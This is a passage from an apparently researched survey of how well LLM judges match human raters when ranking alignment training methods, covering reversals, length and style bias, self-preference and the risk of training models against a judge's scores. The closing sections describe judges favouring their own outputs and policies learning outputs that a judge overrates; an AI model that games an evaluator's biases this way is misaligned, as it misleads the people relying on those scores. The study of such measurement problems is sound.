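A related experiment used the single GPT-4 prompt both to supply the preferences and to judge the answers, and best-of-1024 sampling finished far ahead of PPO. With human preferences and human raters, PPO was ahead, by 55.1% to 50.7%. Dubois and colleagues call this a strong disagreement with the human results. However, the human gap of 4.4 points is just inside its margin of error, and here too the two comparisons used different models as well as different judges. The GPT-4 prompt agreed with people on single comparisons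 at least as often as the panel did. Dubois and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the prompt giving nearly the same verdict every time, which kept the simulation from reproducing the point at which more optimisation starts to make answers worse in human judgement.

### Guanaco-7B, third or last

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest change of rank. The method stores each of the base model's weights in four bits and trains only small added layers, so a very large model can be fine-tuned on a single graphics card. Dettmers and colleagues used it to make Guanaco, a family of LLaMA models in four sizes, fine-tuned on a crowd-sourced set of dialogues.

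Eight chatbots answered 80 prompts. GPT-4 compared every pair of answers to each prompt, and so did workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with three per comparison. Elo ratings summarise the results. They work like Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of about 64%.

| Model | Humans: Elo (rank) | GPT-4 as judge: Elo (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1176 (1) | 1348 (1) |
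| Guanaco-65B | 1023 (2) | 1022 (2) |
| Guanaco-7B | 1010 (3) | 879 (8) |
| Guanaco-33B | 1009 (4) | 992 (3) |
| Vicuna-13B | 984 (5) | 974 (4) |
| Guanaco-13B | 975 (6) | 913 (6) |
| ChatGPT | 916 (7) | 966 (5) |
| Bard | 909 (8) | 902 (7) |

People and GPT-4 put six of the 28 pairs in opposite orders, and five of those six include Guanaco-7B. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.57, and it would be 0.90 without Guanaco-7B. Leaving out only GPT-4, which was judging its own answers, gives 0.43, the figure that Dettmers and colleagues report. GPT-4 rated itself 172 points higher than people rated it, but it came first in both rankings.

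The published intervals don't help much in deciding whether Guanaco-7B's fall is real. GPT-4's ratings have margins of ±1, but these reflect only how the ratings varied when the order of the matches was shuffled 10,000 times. They don't include the uncertainty from using a sample of only 80 prompts. The human ratings have no published margins.

Each model played 560 matches. If these were independent, its overall win rate would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, or 29 Elo points. The true margin must be wider, because each model used the same 80 answers against all seven opponents. Third and sixth place in the human ranking are only 35 Elo points apart, so Guanaco-7B could easily have come sixth.

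The disagreement over Guanaco-7B and ChatGPT is much harder to attribute to noise. The human ratings imply that Guanaco-7B would beat ChatGPT 63% of the time, while GPT-4's ratings imply 38%. If each figure came from 80 direct matches, both would fall just outside the range expected from chance, on opposite sides of 50%. GPT-4 also ranked Guanaco-7B last on a second set of 953 prompts, so the low ranking wasn't limited to the first 80. No human raters judged the second set.

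It is less clear how far to trust the human rankings. The workers agreed with one another only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) of 0.42, and they agreed less when both chatbots were strong. GPT-4's agreement with their majority vote was weaker, at 0.25. Dettmers and colleagues also disagreed with each other about many of the answers when they compared ChatGPT and Guanaco-65B themselves. It would be slightly surprising if a seven-billion-parameter model were better than a 13-billion-parameter one with the same training, so GPT-4's order is more plausible for that pair. The smaller model's 35-point lead in the human ratings is too small to count against that order.

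This reversal is between chatbots, not training methods. The Guanaco models share their training and differ in size, and ChatGPT has a different base model. Only Vicuna-13B and Guanaco-13B have the same base model and different training. Vicuna-13B was fully fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. People and GPT-4 both rated it above Guanaco-13B. Its expected win rate against Guanaco-13B is 59% from GPT-4's ratings but 51% from the human ratings, which give it almost no lead.

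### Newer judges

To show that a current LLM judge reverses the human ranking of two training methods, a study needs to apply both methods to the same base model. People then need to judge the same answers as the LLM, without knowing which method produced each one. Few published reversals seem to meet these conditions. Han and Kim's seven supported reversals in 2026 were between different language models, so they provide evidence about the judge but don't isolate the effect of a training method. Several other papers from 2025 and 2026 come close, but each fails to meet at least one condition.

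*MaPPO* (2025) has nearly everything needed to test for a reversal, but it found that human and LLM judges agreed. It compares DPO with a variant that adds prior knowledge to the training objective. People preferred the variant on 59.4% of 1,000 prompts, and GPT-4.1 preferred it on 52.9%, which was indistinguishable from a draw.

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared PPO and DPO with two newer methods: KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, and ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning. All four started from the same LLaMA-7B model. By Llama-3.1-70B's ratings, DPO and KTO were the most factually reliable on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, and PPO best balanced conciseness with offering a useful alternative when refusing a harmful request.

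Three experts checked the judge and agreed with it 81% of the time over 1,920 judgments. But the answers they read came from four other models, including Llama-3.1-70B itself, and none came from the PPO, DPO, KTO or ORPO models, so this check couldn't have shown a reversal between those methods. Agreement was much lower on conciseness, at 63.2% for a choice between two options, so the finding about PPO's balance has the weakest support.

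In *PolyAlign*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained small models with SFT, DPO and a new method called HDPO, which rewards answers that resemble what people would write in the same situation. Human annotators rated 100 outputs per method in English and another 100 in Chinese for usefulness, answerability and naturalness. Two LLM judges also rated outputs, but on eight qualities, including factual grounding, safety and the length and shape of the response. Because the people and the judges answered different questions, any difference between their rankings could come from the questions as easily as from the judges.

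The models that *LSC-DPO* re-evaluated may be the most promising place to look for a new reversal. The SFT model came last on Arena-Hard with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, but first by a wide margin with GPT-4.1. In one of two re-runs, the SFT model scored 26.4%, SimPO 20.1% and DPO 16.3%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. In the other, the SFT model scored 9.2%, and DPO and SimPO about 2% each.

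GPT-4 Turbo ranked the DPO model above the SFT model, and GPT-4.1 ranked them the other way around. If the prompts are comparable, a human comparison of the two models would contradict at least one of the judges. Both models are publicly available. The order of SimPO and DPO is less settled, since SimPO was ahead in the first re-run and DPO was ahead by half a point in the second.

### The cases by type

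| Type | Same base model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Supported reversal | None | Guanaco-7B and ChatGPT (borderline, from Elo ratings) |
| Point reversal only | DPO and PPO on summaries, with the simple prompt; SFT 10k and SFT 52k; best-of-1024 and PPO (with different training preferences) | PPO and ChatGPT (with two different PPO models) |
| Failure to confirm | PPO and SFT on summaries; panel-trained PPO and SFT 10k | PPO and ChatGPT again |
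| Shrinkage | Vicuna-13B and Guanaco-13B | None |

None of these cases is a supported reversal between two training methods on the same base model. The strongest evidence is in the third row, where LLM-judge scores twice showed a large improvement from PPO over supervised fine-tuning and human evaluators saw a much smaller one or none. Overstating an improvement is a less dramatic error than picking the wrong winner, but it may matter as much in practice, since the usual claim for a new method is that it improves on the model it started from.

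The table can include only what researchers chose to measure and publish. It includes the DPO reversal because Rafailov and colleagues published the results for both prompts. If they had published only the results for the concise prompt, readers would have seen 54% from GPT-4 and 58% from people, and would have taken the paper as confirmation that the two agree. A researcher whose first judge prompt disagrees with the human raters has an incentive to try another, and the final paper need not mention the first.

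An LLM judge can also affect which methods reach human evaluation. Dubois and colleagues tested two further methods, Quark and binary reward conditioning, but skipped the human evaluation because both had done badly in the simulator during development. The study therefore couldn't show whether people would have liked either method. The researchers also compared each rater with GPT-4 during data collection and dropped one who agreed with it only about half the time. That rater may well have been clicking at random, but removing people for disagreeing with an LLM makes the human results look a little more like the LLM's.

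## How often judges and people rank differently

No one seems to have directly estimated how often an LLM judge and people pick different winners between two training methods. The recorded cases can't provide an estimate, because they include only what researchers chose to publish. The best available evidence compares whole language models, for which Arena has thousands of human votes. When the models vary widely in quality, a good judge usually ranks fewer than one pair in ten differently from people, but the rate is closer to four in ten when the models' benchmark scores are within two points of each other.

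### Five judges and 4,000 votes

Han and Kim ran the most careful of these comparisons, in late 2026. They fixed their hypotheses, judging prompt and analysis code before collecting the main results. They started with 135,634 Arena battles from April to July 2025, kept the single-turn conversations in which the voter had chosen a winner, and sampled 4,000 of them. The sample covered 33 pairs drawn from nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4, with about 120 votes per pair. Five LLM judges evaluated the same answers the voters had seen. Most other studies compare a judge's ranking on one set of prompts with voters' ranking on another, so a difference between the prompts can be mistaken for a difference in preference between the judge and the voters.

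They expected judges to disagree with people on many single answers (median kappa below 0.6) but still produce nearly the same ranking (median tau above 0.8). The first prediction was right, with a median kappa of 0.22, but the median tau was only 0.67. Excluding the worst judge would have raised it only to 0.78.

The last three columns of the table cover the 23 pairs in which the human votes had a significant winner.

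| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Pairs in opposite order (of 36) | Same winner | Opposite winner | No significant winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
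| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 | 20 | 1 | 2 |

The "opposite winner" column counts supported reversals. The five judges produced 13 in 115 attempts (11%), seven of them from Luna. The other four produced six in 92 (6.5%). A majority vote of all five did no better than the best single judge.

These 23 pairs were fairly easy to rank. With about 120 votes, the winner needs at least about 59% for the result to be significant. The other ten pairs, which include the closest contests, are excluded because the votes didn't establish a winner. The 22 out of 23 for Haiku and Flash-Lite is therefore a success rate on pairs where people had a clear preference.

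The tau column has a different weakness because it relies on a human ranking that is itself an estimate. Another sample of votes might swap some adjacent models. Han and Kim also simulated judges that disagreed with voters at random, as often as the real judges did. Every real judge's tau fell within the simulated range, so a ranking of nine models is too short to distinguish bias from random disagreement.

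Significant wins for the wrong model are more informative, at least for Luna. Random errors pull a win rate towards 50%, so they should produce such a win in fewer than one pair in 40. Luna had seven in 23 pairs. It rated Anthropic's models much higher than the voters did, a kind of preference covered in the next section.

Opus and Sonnet, the larger Anthropic models, agreed with voters less than the cheaper Haiku did, which is slightly surprising. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but they didn't test this. If they are right, a low tau doesn't necessarily mean that a model is a poor judge.

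### What a second judge adds

Researchers without human labels often check a result by repeating it with another company's judge. Han and Kim tested this with their three cheap judges, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite. On average, 80% of a single judge's significant conclusions matched the human winner. The share rose to 90% when they counted only conclusions that two judges shared.

The whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed with each other on all 23 pairs, including the one they both got wrong, so using both was no better than using either alone. Luna reached the same conclusion as the other two on only eight pairs, and seven of those conclusions were right. Someone who started with Haiku and added Luna as a check would have lost 15 correct conclusions, and the remaining eight would have been no more reliable.

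Without human votes, the researcher can't tell which of these situations applies. If two judges disagree, at least one of them differs from people, but the researcher can't tell which one. If they agree, both could be right or they could share a bias.

The judges often disagree with voters on the same battles. All three cheap judges picked a winner in 2,351 battles, and in 15.8% of those all three disagreed with the voter. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. An analysis by Arena's team, which Han and Kim cite, found that even when twelve judges all chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Voter mistakes probably explain some of this, because each battle has a single vote, and if that voter missed an obvious error, every competent judge will disagree with the vote.

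### When votes and verdicts settle

Han and Kim also looked at how many judgments it takes for the winner to stop changing. For each of the 23 pairs in which people preferred one model by at least 60 to 40, they drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 battles. They counted a sample size as sufficient if at least 95% of the samples gave the same winner as the full set of human votes.

| Source | Pairs settled with 25 judgments | Pairs that needed 50 or 100 | Pairs never settled |
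|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite (each) | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Sonnet | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Opus | 14 | 1 | 8 |
| Luna | 3 | 4 | 16 |

When a judge agrees with people about the winner, its verdicts are less noisy than individual votes. On most of the pairs that needed 50 or more votes, 25 verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite were enough. But when a judge leans the other way, collecting more of its verdicts doesn't bring it round. (The test favours the voters a little, since the right answer is defined as the result of their own full set of votes.)

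The study's nine models come from five companies and differ in size, data and much else, so the reversal rates describe differences between products, not between training methods. Han and Kim excluded ties and "both bad" votes, which made up more than a quarter of the eligible votes. They used one judging prompt, in English, although at least 37% of the battles were in other languages. They also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing the results for the three Anthropic judges, a decision they attribute to the trouble of opening another hosting account.

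Most of the supported reversals depend on one judge, Luna, which ran with its reasoning switched off. That may have hurt its performance. But Haiku also ran without reasoning and tied for the best tau, so a judge doesn't need reasoning to match Arena voters on this task.

### Rankings of more models

Two earlier studies found closer agreement with Arena, using more judges and longer rankings. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) tested ten LLMs, each prompted in four ways, and eight reward models. These 48 judges scored the answers of 63 models to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts. The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B using a five-point scale from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", reached a tau of 0.83 with Arena's ranking, which means that about one pair of models in twelve was in the opposite order.

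That figure is a little high because it comes from the best of several versions of the best judge, chosen by comparing them with the human ranking. A researcher who picks a judge prompt without human data can expect a lower figure. How Gera and colleagues asked for the verdict mattered nearly as much as which LLM they used.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, found an even larger effect of this kind. They had twelve LLMs rank 18 models. On the AlpacaEval prompts, GPT-4o's ranking had a tau of 0.75 with Arena's when it chose the better answer, and 0.50 when it rated its preference on a five-point scale. This means that, of the 153 pairs of models, GPT-4o put about 19 in the opposite order from Arena with the first method and about 38 with the second, though it read the same answers both times. GPT-4 Turbo did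 better when choosing the better answer, with a tau of 0.78 on the AlpacaEval prompts and 0.84 on Arena-Hard's. At the other end, Llama 2 7B's ranking on the AlpacaEval prompts correlated slightly negatively with Arena's.

Most of the judges in JuStRank shared some errors. They strongly favoured Athene-70B, a version of Llama 3 70B that the company Nexusflow had trained further, and often ranked it first. They ranked an older GPT-4 model too low. Voters placed it 27th, while its median rank among the judges was 38th. Athene-70B is a worrying example for anyone comparing training methods, because a judge that overrates the model will also overrate Nexusflow's further training.

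Some judges also exaggerated the size of the differences. Where voters preferred the stronger model about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. A judge with equal error rates should understate a lead. But human voters have different tastes, so a judge that consistently sides with the majority will turn a moderate lead into a large one. If the human margin is smaller than the judge's, the judge may therefore have been favouring the stronger side in general rather than one particular method.

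Agreement is much weaker in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), which ranked 22 more recent models with five open-weight judges on Arena-Hard v2.0. Even when a judge compared every pair of models directly, its tau with Arena was only between 0.33 and 0.51, meaning that a quarter to a third of the pairs were in the opposite order. One likely reason is that these models are closer in quality. Another is that the benchmark consists of 500 difficult technical questions and 250 creative writing tasks, while Arena's ranking covers whatever people type.

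They mainly studied the choice of fixed opponent, which they call the anchor. Changing the anchor moved a judge's tau with the human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, about as much as changing the judge did, or more. Very strong and very weak anchors were the worst. OpenAI's o3, for example, beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so with o3 as the anchor, those prompts couldn't help rank the other models.

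A fixed opponent distorts human rankings as well. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) ranked models using only the Arena votes from battles against one chosen opponent. They did this for ten different opponents, and tau with Arena's full ranking was between 0.40 and 0.58. It was lowest for GPT-4 Turbo, the opponent in AlpacaEval 2. Part of the disagreement with the full ranking is noise, since each opponent had only 3,400 to 7,400 battles spread over dozens of models. But the results suggest that some of the disagreement between a benchmark and Arena comes from the fixed opponent and would remain if people did the judging.

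Agreement also depends on the task. For marketing ideas, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) reports that Spearman correlations between LLM judges and human panels were typically 0.35 or less.

### Closely matched models

Pairs of models with very different scores are easy to rank, and they raise these correlations, as they did AlpacaFarm's 0.98. Xu and colleagues therefore recalculated tau using only pairs of models with close benchmark scores. The figures in brackets are the approximate shares of pairs that the benchmark and Arena rank in opposite orders.

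| Benchmark | All pairs | Less than 10 points apart | Less than 5 | Less than 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.87 (7%) | 0.73 (14%) | 0.52 (24%) | 0.20 (40%) |
| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 0.82 (9%) | 0.76 (12%) | 0.62 (19%) | 0.32 (34%) |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 (11%) | 0.47 (27%) | 0.33 (34%) | 0.21 (40%) |

By their estimate, recent papers report an average improvement of about 2 points on these benchmarks. When two models are that close, the benchmark matches Arena's order about 60% of the time, which is not much better than chance. Agreement is slightly better for MT-Bench, with a tau of 0.35 at its typical improvement of half a point.

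SimPO's leads over DPO on the Llama-3-8B base model were 3.8 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard. Going by the table, Arena voters would put about a quarter of pairs with leads like these in the other order. (The two benchmarks agree with each other here, which helps, but both used GPT-4 Turbo as judge, so they are not independent checks.)

Judge error doesn't explain all of the 40%. When two models are close, Arena's own order may be uncertain, so no judge could reliably match it. Gao, Liu and colleagues therefore counted only pairs whose Arena ratings had non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals. Agreement still fell sharply. With GPT-4o as judge on the AlpacaEval prompts, tau dropped by about 0.25 for pairs with ratings about 40 points apart, a gap that corresponds to a human win rate of 56%. That drop adds about 12 percentage points to the share of pairs that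 the judge and Arena order differently.

They also found that a judge's accuracy on single comparisons is a poor guide to how well it will rank models. Even with the AlpacaFarm data, where the comparison and ranking tests used the same answers and human preferences, the order of the judges differed substantially between the two.

### Confirmations

People often confirm the judge's result, as in MaPPO's comparison with DPO. The best-known example is Gemma-2-9B-it. Training it with SimPO raised its score on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 from 51.1% to 72.4%, and its rank on Arena, where people vote, rose from 36th to 25th. In September 2024 it was the highest-ranked model there with under ten billion parameters.

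The Arena result that Meng and colleagues report compares only the Gemma model before and after SimPO, not SimPO with DPO. The DPO models that SimPO beat in the main experiments started from Llama 3 and Mistral. The Gemma model also had better training data, because a stronger reward model had chosen its preferred and rejected answers. This reward model significantly improved performance when Meng and colleagues tried it in their other experiments. Some of the 11-place gain may therefore come from the data, and a DPO model trained on the same data might have gained some of those places too.

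Other confirmations have a similar limitation. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained with PPO against the SFT models they started from, and human raters and GPT-4 agreed on which were better. This is useful evidence, but a trained model is usually much better than its starting point, and LLM judges are good at detecting large differences.

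Human checks can also be too small to confirm much. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, trained four models with a reward that combines a checklist for each prompt, an overall score and automatic checks of requirements such as length. With GPT-4.1 as judge, all four improved on Arena-Hard v2.0 and two writing benchmarks. Three non-expert annotators also compared answers without knowing which model wrote them, but the researchers describe this as a sanity check rather than a statistically powered evaluation.

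According to Xu and colleagues, more than 90% of recent work on preference optimization reports only automatic AlpacaEval results, with no human evaluation. The known cases in which people confirmed or reversed an LLM judge's ranking all come from the few papers that include one, so counting them wouldn't give a reliable rate of disagreement.

### Two methods that differ slightly

Reversal rates from comparisons of whole models could be too high or too low for comparisons of training methods. Two versions of one base model share much of their knowledge and style, so a judge's bias toward, say, Anthropic's models would affect both equally and cancel out, which should make reversals rarer. But reversals could be more common because preference training often changes the length and formatting of answers, which affect judges' ratings, and the real differences between methods tend to be small.

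As a rough model, suppose the difference between the judge's win rate and the human win rate varies across comparisons, following a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ percentage points. If people prefer method A to method B in $50 + d$ percent of cases, then with unlimited data the judge ranks B higher with probability $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability falls as $d$ grows.

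| Human win rate | $\sigma = 3$ | $\sigma = 6$ | $\sigma = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 25% | 37% | 42% |
| 55% | 5% | 20% | 31% |
| 60% | under 0.1% | 5% | 16% |

Any value of $\sigma$ is a guess. In the recorded comparisons on a shared base model, the judge's and the human win rates typically differed by 4 to 16 points. Sampling error inflates those gaps, and large gaps are more likely to attract attention, so 6 seems reasonable and 10 rather pessimistic. With $\sigma = 6$, the judge would pick the wrong method about a third of the time when people prefer one method by 52 to 48, and one time in 20 when they prefer it by 60 to 40.

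Sampling error in the judge's own results adds to this. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated that detecting a 55% win rate takes about 617 comparisons with a clear winner. When the two methods are each compared with a fixed opponent, many prompts don't separate them, so the test needs between 1,012 and 1,372 prompts. That is more than AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard or MT-Bench contains. They recommend comparing a new method directly with the one it is meant to improve on, which wastes fewer prompts. Direct comparison doesn't reduce $\sigma$, because the judge's preferences stay the same.

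Readers of a paper see the judge's lead and have to guess the human one. The table also gives the chance that a judge's lead of 2, 5 or 10 points is in the wrong direction, if readers have no prior expectation about the size of the difference between the two methods. Most new methods probably make only a small difference, which makes the judge's lead more likely to be in the wrong direction. If human leads typically vary by about 3 points around zero and $\sigma$ is 6, a judge's 5-point lead is in the wrong direction about 35% of the time, compared with 20% in the table.

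## Judge errors that change which method wins

A judge's errors can change which method wins when they depend on a trait that is more common in one method's answers than in the other's. If the judge instead favors whichever answer comes first, running each comparison in both orders gives both methods the same advantage. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes Google's warning, in its guidance on auditing LLM judges, that they can give too much credit to long answers, to grammar and formatting, and to responses from related models. Answers from different training methods can differ in all of these. Training a model to score well with the judge can distort the ranking more, because the model learns to produce answers that the judge overrates.

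### Length and style

Preference training tends to make answers longer and more heavily formatted. If the preferred answer in most training pairs is the longer one, the model can learn to write longer answers as easily as better ones. DPO's implicit reward is also a sum over tokens, so a long answer has more tokens with which to widen the reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers. This is one reason SimPO divides by length. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't create this pressure because it trains the model to imitate example answers, whatever their length.

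A judge that likes length more than people do will therefore be more accurate on one method's wins than on the other's. Suppose it agrees with people 75% of the time on average, but $b$ more often when people prefer the longer answer and $b$ less often when they prefer the shorter one. Suppose also that method A's answer is the longer one on a share $q$ of the prompts, and that people themselves don't care about length. Then the accuracies $s$ and $t$ and the threshold $h^*$ from the earlier model become

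$$s = 0.75 + b(2q-1), \qquad t = 0.75 - b(2q-1), \qquad h^* = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2b(2q-1).$$

If each method's answer is the longer one on half the prompts, the bias cancels out. If A's answer is longer on 90% of prompts and $b$ is 0.10, then $s$ is 0.83, $t$ is 0.67, and the judge favours A whenever people prefer it in more than 34% of comparisons.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval tries to remove this bias after the judging. For a model $m$, an opponent $o$ and an instruction $x$, it fits

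$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_o + \phi_m \tanh\frac{\Delta}{\text{sd}(\Delta)} + (\psi_m - \psi_o)\gamma_x\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers and $\gamma_x$ the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function levels off, so beyond some point extra length makes little difference. The $\phi_m$ term is the one that the correction sets to zero.

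The regression can separate length from quality only because the length difference varies from prompt to prompt. If a method made every answer 300 words longer than the opponent's, the length term would be nearly constant, and the regression couldn't separate it from $\theta_m$. The correction also removes the benefit of length whether or not the extra words were useful, and it doesn't adjust for headings, bullet points or tone.

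Formatting may bias LLM judges more than answer order does. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on pairs of answers built to isolate one bias at a time. Style bias, mostly a preference for Markdown formatting over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 across the judges, while order bias was at most 0.04. Researchers routinely swap the order of the answers but rarely control for formatting.

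The judges also differed in how they treated length. Llama and two Gemini models favored longer answers (+0.24 to +0.44), GPT-4o was about neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored shorter ones (−0.12). If one method produces longer answers than another, replacing a Gemini judge with Claude could be enough to change the winner. A similar difference might explain why GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1 ranked the Llama-3-8B SFT and DPO models in opposite orders on Arena-Hard, but that is a guess.

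#### What DPO changed, according to the judge

In *Style over Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) examined what a judge was rewarding when it preferred one training method. They had GPT-4o mini judge Arena-Hard answers overall and on five separate qualities. The models they compared included Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on either Magpie or Tulu 2, each with and without DPO. The scores below are relative to an early version of GPT-4, whose score is set at 50.

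| Quality | Magpie | Magpie + DPO | Tulu 2 | Tulu 2 + DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 40.8 | 67.8 | 14.2 | 38.4 |
| Style | 47.2 | 72.8 | 17.9 | 44.6 |
| Completeness | 46.7 | 73.9 | 14.0 | 44.0 |
| Correctness | 44.2 | 54.4 | 33.8 | 43.7 |
| Safety | 49.6 | 51.0 | 48.4 | 49.4 |
| Conciseness | 28.2 | 17.0 | 58.2 | 28.4 |

DPO raised the overall scores by 27 and 24 points. The gains in style and completeness were about as large, but correctness rose by only 10 points each time and conciseness fell sharply. Someone who cared mainly about correctness would still have preferred the DPO models, by a much smaller margin. (The judge gave all six verdicts together, so its overall impression may have coloured the rest, and the match between style and the overall score may be partly an artefact.)

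A second experiment avoids this problem by changing the answers instead of asking the judge for its reasons. Feuer and colleagues altered all the answers of the Magpie model with DPO, one way at a time, and reran the benchmark. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%. Compressing the answers as far as possible lowered it by 63%, and a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. Going by these numbers, a method that made answers shorter and more accurate could easily lose to one that did the opposite.

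The experiment shows that this judge gives little weight to facts. It doesn't show that people give them more, because Feuer and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the altered answers. People dislike sarcasm too, and Arena voters also miss factual errors.

For eight leading models, Arena-Hard's judge scores had a correlation of 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. Arena's human votes correlated somewhat more strongly with them, at 0.65 and 0.68. This suggests that the judge gives more weight to style than human voters do, but with only eight models, the 95% interval around the 0.51 correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.9.

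Feuer and colleagues tested the same question on a larger scale with their own benchmark, SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, with 152,380 items in total. SFT models trained on more data tended to do better in all three areas, and Arena-Hard was the only measure that didn't fit this pattern. They concluded that LLM-judge scores don't track these concrete measures, and that SFT contributes more to performance on them than preference optimization does. If they are right, researchers who rank methods by judge score have focused mostly on preference optimization, the training stage that matters less in these three areas.

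### Self-preference

Arena's research team reported in September 2026 that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. If this is a simple ratio, a model whose answers voters chose 40% of the time would choose its own answers 68% of the time as judge. It would rank itself above any opponent against which it won more than about 29% of human votes. The ratio is an average and surely doesn't hold for every pair of models, but a bias half as large could still reverse many close contests.

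Models seem to favour their own writing partly because they recognise it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own text from that of other models and people with better-than-chance accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned models to get better or worse at this, the strength of their self-preference changed along with it.

Recognition seems to explain only part of a judge's preference for its own answers. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but that removing the stylistic differences between the answers more fully brought it back. A judge may also score its own answers higher for their content, because it makes the same choices and mistakes when judging as when writing.

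#### Whether the judge's own answers are better

Strong models often write better answers than their opponents, so a judge that prefers its own answer isn't necessarily biased. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) therefore uses tasks whose answers can be checked, such as maths problems. A judge is right to pick its own correct answer over a wrong one, so self-preference is harmful only when the judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one. This test doesn't work for a request such as a travel blog post, which has no single correct answer.

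A judge that can't solve a problem will sometimes vote for a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. When that answer is its own, the mistake can look like self-preference, so even wrong votes need to be compared with a baseline. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested earlier findings of self-preference against a suitable baseline on 37,448 queries, and only 51% of those findings remained statistically significant.

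Human judgments offer another way to hold quality constant. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare a judge's scores for its own answers with gold-standard judgments of the same answers, because the usual measures mix self-preference with quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) makes a similar comparison using expert annotations, nine judges and over 5,000 answers, and still finds self-bias in some models, such as GPT-4o. But Garg (2026) tested judges on fiction in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* and found that they favoured stories from their own model family only slightly.

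Self-preference is real, but probably about half as common as the first studies suggested. The same objection doesn't fully apply to Arena's 70% figure, because the figure comes from comparing judges with voters, who would also choose the better answer if they could recognise it. It may still include cases where the judge noticed an error that the voter missed.

Self-preference also can't explain most of the disagreement between judges and voters. Voters often rejected answers that all twelve judges in Arena's analysis had picked, but at most two of those judges could have written the answers in a given battle, so the rest had no answer of their own to favour. The judges may all have favoured certain formatting, or they may have been right and the voters wrong.

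#### How it reaches training methods

A judge's preference for a model family largely cancels out when the two models being compared share the same base and training pairs. On AlpacaEval, where both are compared against GPT-4 Turbo, self-preference should also lower their win rates by roughly the same amount without changing their order.

The risk is greater when the methods learn from different data. Suppose method A fine-tunes a model on answers written by GPT-4, while method B uses answers that people wrote or chose. A's model picks up some of GPT-4's phrasing and structure, and a GPT-4 judge may then prefer that model's answers for the same reasons it prefers its own. This raises $s$ and lowers $t$, just as a length bias does when A writes longer answers. The same can happen if GPT-4 didn't write the answers in A's training pairs but chose which ones were preferred.

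Using a judge from another company removes the direct relationship, but the judge may still be biased. GPT-6 Luna's preference for Anthropic's models was the strongest provider preference in Han and Kim's data.

### Training against the judge

In the cases so far, the judge had fixed errors, and a method benefited from them by accident. If training uses the judge's scores as a reward, it will steer the model toward outputs that the judge overrates.

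Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the gold standard and had it score a large set of answers from 0 to 9. They then trained small Qwen3 models to reproduce these scores, some directly and others after reasoning. They used the small judges' scores as the reward to train three other language models with GRPO, and gpt-oss-120b scored those models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

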